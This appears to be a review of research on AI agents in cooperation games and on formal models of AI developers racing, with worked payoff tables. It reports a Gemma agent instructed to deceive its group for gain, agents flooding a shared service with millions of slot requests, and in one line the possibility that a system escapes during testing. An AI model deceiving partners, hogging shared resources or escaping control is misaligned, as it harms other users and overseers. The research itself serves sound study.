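| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
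| Llama 4 Scout | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 44% | 20% | 5% |

A short memory helped all four, but a long one hurt three. Across all models and games, long memory reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations, with three runs for each setting. When Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in view but replaced most of them with invented records of cooperation, cooperation largely recovered, so the length of the prompt was not the cause. A real defection stays in the prompt for 80 rounds and gives each agent a continuing reason to retaliate. The grim trigger has the same weakness, because it sustains restraint only if nobody defects even once. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which long memories also reduced cooperation among people.

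They also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. With 80 rounds in memory, its cooperation in the public goods game rose from 50% to nearly 100%, and it also rose in three games not in the training data. This suggests that the kind of reasoning matters more than the amount. But 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

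### Paying a fair share whatever the stakes

An agent that contributes may not be responding to the situation at all. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with a *collective-risk dilemma*, a game researchers devised to study how groups decide whether to prevent climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose everything with probability *p*.

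If everyone in a group pays an equal share, each member ends with 20 units for certain. If no one pays, each can expect 40 × (1 − *p*) units, which is more than 20 when the risk *p* is below one half. A group therefore maximizes its expected payoff by paying nothing when the risk is low and exactly 120 units in total when it is high. In the original experiment, half of the human groups reached the target at a risk of 90%, and none did at 10%.

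Huynh and colleagues ran groups of identical models at eleven levels of risk, from 0 to 100%. Averaged over these levels, the best possible payoff is 25.5 units per player.

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
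| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Four of the five models contributed about as much when there was no risk as when there was some. A contribution helps nobody at zero risk, so neither generosity nor caution can explain this. Grok's groups always reached the target but kept contributing long afterward. Qwen's agents contributed their share for nine rounds, but almost all of them contributed nothing in the tenth.

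When asked separately, several models could correctly say which strategy earned more at a given risk, but they contributed the same amount regardless. Replacing words like "disaster" and "must" with neutral ones made little difference at zero risk. But when the prompt stated that only the agent's own cash payoff mattered, zero-risk contributions fell to 0.3 units for Claude and 1.4 for Gemini. Both still contributed a full share at a risk of 10%. With that prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

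Older and smaller models also seem to follow a fixed habit. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared Qwen 2.5 models with people in a ten-round, four-player public goods game. People gave about 0.9 fewer of their 20 tokens each round as they learned that others were free-riding, while the models' contributions rose slightly. The largest model still gave its usual amount in the last round, even when the prompt pointed out that it was the last, whereas some of the newer models in Affonso's experiments had stopped cooperating by then.

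High cooperation rates in these games are therefore weak evidence that a model will look after a shared resource, because an equal split of 120 among six players over ten rounds is easy to find. A model that has learned to contribute equal shares may do much worse when nobody can tell what a fair share is, or when its owner has told it to consider only the owner's costs.

### Messages, votes and fines

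Communication usually helps agents avoid overusing a shared resource. In GovSim, agents that could not communicate overused the resource by about a fifth more than those that could, but none of them were told to deceive one another. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) told one of four agents to deceive the others and told the other three to be benevolent. All four were copies of a small model, Gemma 3 12B. In each of 30 rounds, they chose between harvesting apples and doing the unrewarded cleaning that keeps the apples growing.

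Messages raised the deceiver's payoff from 3.8 to 7.1 per round and lowered each other agent's payoff from 2.1 to 1.4. The group's total rose from 10.2 to 11.3, less than the deceiver's own gain. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, however, messages helped honest agents and made deceivers less successful. A cheated partner in that game can stop cooperating without hurting anyone but the cheat, whereas a cleaner who stops cleaning also hurts the other cleaners.

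A binding decision may work better than conversation. Gupta and colleagues let some groups vote on a shared fishing rule and let others learn from their more successful neighbours. Groups with only the vote lasted 27 rounds on average, compared with 18 with only the learning and 16 with neither. Voting helped most where agents had started out selfish. One explanation is that agents who learn from their most successful neighbour are often copying whoever overfished last month. But the benefit of voting varied by model, and GPT-4o's groups lasted only 17 rounds with the vote alone.

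Sanctions among peers create a second public goods problem, because an agent that punishes a free-rider bears the expense alone while the whole group benefits from the better behaviour. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, an agent could spend 1 token to take 3 from another agent or give it 1. People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. Most of the cooperative models almost always joined the group with sanctions, while o1-mini joined it only 28% of the time. This doesn't show that sanctions caused the cooperation, because agents chose their own group and cooperative ones may have preferred the rules of the group with sanctions.

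Other work doesn't settle the matter either. Gupta and colleagues found that cooperation in their fishery collapsed faster when they disabled punishment, but they tested this on simple rule-following programs. The language models in Teo's study did no better when they could fine one another, and they imposed some of the fines on contributors.

### Large numbers of similar agents

Most of these games have two to seven players, but thousands of agents may use the same online service. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied larger groups without running a model for every player, by having models write the strategies in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini described strategies in words, half for an agent that cares about the group and half for a selfish one, and then turned them into short programs. The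 programs played 20-round games in groups of 4 to 256, given only the number of others who had cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, the group-minded programs cooperated in 39 to 68% of the situations tested, and the selfish ones in 8 to 14%.

They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The table shows the group's total payoff after 2,000 generations, on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%).

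| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Renewable resource | 91% | 15% |

The decline is partly due to the payoffs in the public goods game. With a multiplier of 2, a player who contributes one point gets back 0.5 points in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and all-cooperator groups earn enough for others to copy them.

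In Huynh and colleagues' simulation, a larger population favoured the fair-share model, Gemini, when the risk was moderate or high. This seems to contradict Willis and colleagues' result, but Willis and colleagues made the groups bigger, while Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six and increased the number of agents who could copy one another from 6 to 30. When agents compare themselves only with the five others in their own group, whoever contributes least looks most successful. When they can also compare themselves with agents in other groups, members of a group that met its target can look successful too. So a large population isn't necessarily harmful if its members share resources in small groups.

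Similarity among agents adds a different danger. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an August 2026 experiment in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that each asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Twenty such programs could send that many requests in a little over an hour. Anthropic doesn't give the number of agents or runs, or say how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had sent fewer requests, so the effect of the excess requests on the number of jobs accepted is unknown.

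Copies of one model tend to do the same thing at the same time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their working copy of a project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Suppose that 1,000 agents use a service that can handle 100 aggressive users, and that each agent has a 5% chance of turning aggressive on a given day. If they decide independently, about 50 turn aggressive each day, and the number almost never reaches 100. If they are copies that react identically to the same events, all 1,000 turn aggressive on 5% of days and none do on the rest. The average is 50 either way, but only the copies crash the service, and they do so without a gradual rise in traffic that might serve as a warning.

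Uniformity can also protect a resource. In the collective-risk game, groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents never missed their target because nearly every copy contributed exactly its share, whereas Qwen's copies all contributed too little. Mixing models isn't automatically safer. When Huynh and colleagues put one Qwen agent among five Geminis, the group failed in 19 of 30 games because exact shares left no margin for a single missed contribution.

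### From games to real services

The cooperation rates in these studies probably don't predict how agents will behave in real use, because they vary enormously between models and can change when a prompt gains a sentence or ten more rounds of history. Comparisons within a study are more informative, and several suggest that large deployments will cooperate less. Many of the best results came from small groups of copies of the same model, which often had no stated goal of their own or could talk to each other. Agents sharing a real service may be numerous and anonymous, each instructed to serve a different customer. On the other hand, Anthropic expects agents in the real world to act less alike than its own did, since they will have different histories and come from different companies. Real services can also limit how many requests each user makes, which most of these games don't allow.

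Automated traffic has already overloaded shared services. Willis and colleagues cite programs that competed to download as much training data for language models as they could from small code-hosting websites. Together, the programs sent so much traffic that some sites went down, as if under a deliberate attack. This isn't evidence about how language-model agents choose, because the programs may not have used a model to decide how fast to download. But their operators had the same incentives as the fishermen who share a lake in GovSim, except that the fishermen lose their own future catch when the stock collapses, while a company that has finished copying a website loses little if the site goes down. Most of the harm falls on the people who run the site and those who use it.

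## When do AI developers race faster than they would jointly choose?

AI developers can share a risk much as the fishermen in GovSim share a lake. If one skimps on safety and causes a disaster, the others suffer too, though the one that skimped may already have gained a lead. In a *race to the bottom*, each competitor lowers its standards to keep up, until everyone's standards are lower than the competitors would jointly choose. Whether developers would jointly choose a slower race depends on how dangerous the race is and who bears the damage, and the formal models make different assumptions about both.

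### A race in a single move

The formal work begins with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report published in a journal in 2016. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

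Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Skill matters more when µ is large, because capabilities then differ widely and skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), and teams choose complete safety if that number is above 1. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for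 five. Each extra team makes the others less likely to win at their old level of safety, so they have less to lose by lowering it.

Armstrong and colleagues also let the teams learn about capabilities before choosing. The table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas when *e* = 1 and µ = 2.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
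|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When all teams' capabilities are public, the strongest team takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. The other patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and µ is large, adding teams can lower the risk, since only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

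In this model, less enmity always means less danger, because a team that cares less about who wins has less reason to take risks. But the teams choose only once, so the model leaves out restraint that depends on what rivals do, such as slowing down after a rival does.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. One objection is that a firm that slows down alone will lose to one that doesn't. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would still slow down without being forced to by a government.

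At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen at any time while the more capable firm is above the threshold, but not while both firms are at or below it. The *hazard* is the rate at which the disaster arrives, given that it has not yet happened, and it stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold. Even if the firms pause, existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up with them.

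Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability *A*₁ whose rival has capability *A*₂ earns profit at the rate

e^(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂).

Each firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance equally. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*, so a higher *r* means they are less patient.

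The two most important rules are racing and pacing. Under the racing rule, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing rule, firms tied at the safety threshold advance with it at speed *g*, so they never enter the danger zone. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader does whatever is best for itself, which may mean waiting.

If one firm slows alone from full speed to *g*, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)α. If both firms slow, each firm's profit growth falls by only (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival's progress now hurts it less. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two numbers with the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would cost racing firms as much as the changing one they face. They prove there are three cases.

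| Effective hazard | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two numbers | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing |

In one example, α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2 and *r* = 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between them and puts the firms in the middle case. Slowing down is worth 0.9 in avoided risk, but it gives up 0.5 if both firms do it and 1 if only one does.

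Per unit of initial profit, two firms that start level on the threshold are each worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 0.4 if both pace forever. If both race forever, each is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + 0.9), or about 0.345. Both would therefore rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Suppose the leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.2 and its rival has 0.1. If the leader slows to speed 1/2 while the rival stays at full speed, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then paces too, the leader ends up with about 0.370. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race again too, and has given up its lead for a short period of safety. It then ends up with 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

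The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make racing the best reply to a rival that will always race.

These firms face a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe the AI race. Each wants to pace if it expects the other to pace, and to race if it expects the other to race. A firm that starts racing while its rival paces gets 0.345 instead of 0.4, because the rival sees it and races too. An agreement to pace could hold without fines if each firm could see what the other was doing. *The Selfish Moratorium*, Moral Weights' summary of a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, similarly argues that racing is not always the dominant strategy for countries, and that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest.

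When the hazard is low, both firms can do better by racing than by pacing. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.4, two racing firms are worth 0.417 each, compared with 0.4 each if they both pace. An agreement to slow down would therefore make both worse off.

But 0.4 is "low" only compared with what the firms gain. In one unit of time, racing multiplies their profits by about 2.7 and carries a 33% chance of disaster. If they never stop, disaster is eventually certain. The firms accept this because they count only the loss of their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms gave any weight to the rest of society's losses. So even when an industry races at exactly the speed its members would jointly choose, the race may still be a problem solely because of the losses to outsiders.

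Above the upper cutoff, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A leader on the threshold does better by pacing for a while, even if its rival never does, because the risk it avoids outweighs the lead it gives up. A greater hazard therefore favours pacing, as do faster safety research and more patient firms, but none of these guarantees a safe outcome from every starting point. A leader already far above the threshold keeps racing even under the pacing rule, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing too much risk in the meantime.

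These three cases concern equilibria in which firms respond only to everyone's current position. When firms can also respond to past behaviour, they must race at a low hazard only if they are impatient enough. With α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard of 0.4, the proof requires a discount rate above 4.6, but the example's rate is 3. In the middle case, firms can sustain pacing with a grim trigger, under which any deviation leads to permanent racing, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff.

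### Models that rivals cannot see

So far we have assumed that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, but real companies develop models internally for some time before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until a capability is deployed, it is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger.

A firm can now speed up in secret. By the time its rival notices, the firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can then start racing too, but it can never catch up while the firm stays at full speed.

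With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4, while breaking away would be worth 0.417 if the rival never noticed and 0.345 if it noticed at once. The two options are equal, by Fudenberg and Koh's formula, when the rival takes about 0.61 units of time to notice, during which a pacing firm's profits grow by about 36%. With a longer lag, the pacing equilibrium disappears, although both firms would still rather pace than race.

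Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to make pacing work, while above the upper cutoff, pacing can continue at any lag. Both firms racing is also a possible outcome at every lag, in the broad sense that neither would gain by changing its whole plan alone. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which assesses AI systems for dangerous capabilities, look at their internal progress. Their model understates one danger of secrecy, since a real system might do damage inside the company or escape during testing, before release.

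Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster happens, because neither would follow the other in time. If they learn quickly enough, both eventually stop, but each would like to stop second. More transparency can then make things worse at first, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Clark (2026), *Import AI 468*. The faster a firm can confirm that its rival has stopped, the less it loses by waiting, so a firm that would have stopped unconditionally now waits. With still faster detection, early stopping becomes an equilibrium again.

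AI developers race faster than they would jointly choose when trust between them is at an intermediate level. Each firm's trust depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, but when it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

### Three reasons for a lab to hurry

Fudenberg and Koh identify when racing is possible but don't estimate how fast an actual industry would go. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race between three labs during a takeoff period, which runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research for the whole period. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

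A lab that finishes earlier collects the value of its business sooner and has a better chance of becoming the market leader, a position only one lab can hold. Under Gan's assumption about how strongly timing affects that chance, a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins with probability 55%, compared with one third if all three were level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

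Going slower reduces danger because safety research continues during the delay. At Gan's rate of learning, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Without this learning, delay would only lengthen the time spent with dangerous systems, and neither racing labs nor coordinating ones would want to slow down.

Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole period. Under a common rule that serves the three labs together, they accept another month of delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. This threshold is the monthly discount rate, the share of value lost by getting everything a month later. The prize doesn't affect the common rule because one of the labs will win it in any case.

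A lab acting alone requires a larger reduction, for two reasons. First, if its research causes a catastrophe, all three labs lose everything, but it counts only its own loss, one third of the total. Gan calls this the *hazard externality*, and it triples the required reduction to 0.75 points. Second, the contest for the prize adds 7.5 points, bringing the total to about 8.3, or 33 times what the common rule requires. The table shows what happens when one or both of these effects are absent. The 37 months in the third row follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other rows come directly from Gan's results.

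| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 0.06% is less extreme than it looks because computing power in the model doubles every six months, growing about a thousandfold in five years. If the common rule could delay takeoff by at most 12 months, the labs would use 7.7% and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%.

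Gan assumes the 18 months, then sets the contest's sensitivity so that the labs race that fast. That speed and the 75% probability of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are its judgements rather than measurements. The 69 months is a result that depends on those inputs. The comparison shows that if labs do race at that speed under that much danger, impatience and the hazard externality are much too weak to explain it, and something like a contest must explain the rest. It can't show how fast real labs race.

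It is less clear how much of the extra risk comes from the contest, because the answer depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%. The two forces multiply each other, since a lab that counts a third of the danger puts three times as much relative weight on every advantage of speed, including the prize. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the two figures fall to 69% and 20%. If that probability is below about 12%, or if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no contest of this kind can make the labs choose the assumed speed.

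One careful lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three drops to 0.06%, the others slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A pledge by all three to go slowly wouldn't hold either, since each would gain by speeding up again. This differs from the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh because Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't respond to a rival that breaks its promise.

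### Publishing the findings

Gan also considers the case where every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. In the model, the labs slow to the pace of the common rule, though one might expect them to race faster.

The contest disappears because no lab can get ahead. The hazard externality disappears too. Each lab's work is now one third of a common pool, so extra research brings its own arrival forward by only a third as much as before but adds the same danger. The lab still ignores two thirds of the harm, but its smaller gain from speed cancels this out.

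This depends on labs publishing everything immediately. A delay gives the publishing lab a head start, and private research outside the pool gives labs a reason to hurry again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals that could read the findings. The only catastrophe it considers is a loss of control over AI, so it doesn't count the harm that criminals or terrorists might do with published methods.

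Openness thus raises the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, helps sustain pacing in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, and removes the race in Gan's ideal case. These results are compatible because something different becomes public in each. In the first, teams learn how strong every team is before making a single choice, and can use that knowledge only to decide how much risk to take. In the second, firms see a rival speed up in time to respond. In Gan's case, they get the rival's discoveries, not just information about how far ahead the rival is.

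### More competitors, more danger?

In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four. These figures assume that adding labs doesn't change the total danger at a given research share. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down when others enter, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that splitting an industry into more firms makes it more dangerous. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people, and divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is divided among more firms, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Above a critical number of firms, they keep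 racing even though they expect to lose from AGI.

Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda's own policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it might as well take part and hope to win. This is a stronger claim than that firms take too much risk for a prize, because each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI but can't bring that about by staying out. Giving every firm more resources makes AGI arrive sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are more.

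The effect of the number of competitors varies between models, however. In an earlier model of a dangerous race, Polborn (2025) finds that most of the problem arises when a second competitor enters, and that further competitors reduce recklessness. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that competing firms may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk themselves. Anyone arguing for merging AI companies on safety grounds would have to establish which of these models fits the industry.

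### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger encourages restraint, but Tan (2026) concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a larger shared disaster doesn't deter anyone.

Two countries are close to building AGI. The one that deploys it first pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V* to the leader, and with probability 1 − π it causes a disaster that costs each country *D*. If the follower gets nothing from a safe system, the payoffs are

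leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from the disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

For example, let π = 1/2, *I* = 1 and *D* = 10. A country prefers leading to following if *V* is above 2, but deploying has a positive expected value only if *V* is above 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the *suicide region*. At *V* = 6, the leader expects to lose 3 and the follower expects to lose 5, so each country races to lead. A planner who counted the disaster's cost to both countries would deploy only if *V* was above 22. If *D* doubles, the suicide region grows, but the countries' incentive to lead stays the same.

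This gets worse when a country thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, it also expects leading to reduce the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the country would deploy even if AGI were worth almost nothing to it. Reducing the risk is worth more when the disaster would be worse, which gives such a country more reason to hurry.

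The algebra is correct, but it compares leading only with following. It assumes that if one country waits, its rival will immediately deploy an equally dangerous system. If both waited at *V* = 6, each would get 0 instead of losing 3, and safety research would have time to improve π. The size of the disaster would then affect the decision again. Tan says the model applies once the race is under way and the rival's acceleration is the default. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide beforehand whether to race, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The suicide region therefore describes what happens to a country that has given up on influencing its rival, and the model can't be used to determine whether any particular pair of rivals is in that situation.

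### Who loses if it goes wrong

All five approaches make the developers bear some of the disaster. They differ mainly in what a developer can achieve by being careful alone.

| Model | What a disaster does to the players | What one player's caution achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Every team gets nothing | A safer AI if the team wins, but a smaller chance of winning |
| Fudenberg and Koh (pacing model) | Both firms lose all future profits | Safety until the rival catches up, and lasting safety if the rival then paces too |
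| Gan | Every lab loses its whole value | About a quarter of what a common rule would achieve |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms suffer even if they stayed out | Slower rivals, if the commitment is credible |
| Tan | Each country loses *D* | Nothing, because the rival deploys anyway |

The last column explains much of the disagreement about whether racing is rational. A leader has a reason to pause if doing so might persuade its rival to slow down, but a developer that expects the disaster to come from someone else has no such reason, however much it fears the disaster.

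None of these models includes the losses of people who aren't players. As with the ten developers who skip safety tests, an agreement that is ideal for every lab could still leave outsiders with most of the damage. Outsiders would also lose if useful systems arrived years later, and Gan's model omits the benefits to customers too. The pace that three labs would jointly choose could therefore be too fast for everyone else or, if the danger is small enough, too slow.

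## Does competition make AI developers less careful in practice?

Many people who study AI expect competition to make developers careless. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. The experts put competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems among the five most severe. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody took extra precautions. With practical precautions, their estimate fell below 10%. But the experts may have been relying partly on race models like those above, so their answers aren't an independent test of the models, and observing what people and companies do is a better one.

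### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play rival companies online. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 if the rival chose Safe and 2 if the rival chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

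The race has a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so nobody knows which round will be the last. The player who is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. The winner, but not the loser, may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

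The table gives each player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length, if both players always make the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 |

Two players who could agree on one of these options would narrowly prefer Unsafe at 10% and strongly prefer Safe at 60% or 90%. But even at 90%, a player who has agreed to choose Safe gains by choosing Unsafe once. One Unsafe choice in nine rounds carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and against a rival who always chooses Safe, it wins the player the whole prize instead of half. The player's expected points rise from 59 to about 99.

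Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices that 338 of them made from the second round on. These players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. In the two riskier treatments, they chose Unsafe much more often than a pair deciding together would.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% treatment later, and its players came from a different mix of countries (69% were South African, compared with 23% at 60%). Once they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference between 10% and the other treatments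 was no longer statistically clear.

The result in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which looked for patterns the researchers had not predicted. The clearest pattern was that, after a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of a player replying with Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival switched to Unsafe as if the rival stayed with Safe. In the type of analysis originally planned, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect was less than half as large and just missed statistical significance. Some of the pattern may therefore reflect pairs in which both people were inclined to take risks anyway.

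The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each additional step they were behind. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and leaving each player's first choice out of the analysis made it non-significant (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further behind were less likely to choose it again. Across all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. These last two findings don't rule out an effect of falling behind, because choosing Unsafe is also how a player gets ahead. An experiment would have to assign positions at random to separate the two effects.

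A more basic limit is that everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how careful the same people would have been without one. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier tournament experiments that come closer to this question. People in those experiments often took greater risks when more of the reward went to the winner, or when they were unlikely to win.

### Language models in the same race

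In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often the models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

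GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as people's, but the players behaved differently. Pham and colleagues used a program to sort games into eleven groups with similar moves in the opening rounds. People's games fell into all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of the eleven.

Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high. Given the payoffs above, this is close to what two players would agree on if they could. But Opus 5 was playing against its own copy, and a copy that reasons the same way is an unusually dependable partner, so the result doesn't show how Opus 5 would treat a rival that races.

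The best predictor of a player's next choice also differed between models. For both people and Claude Sonnet 5, it was the rival's last move, although Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe much less often than people did. For GPT-5-nano, it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models, it was the level of risk.

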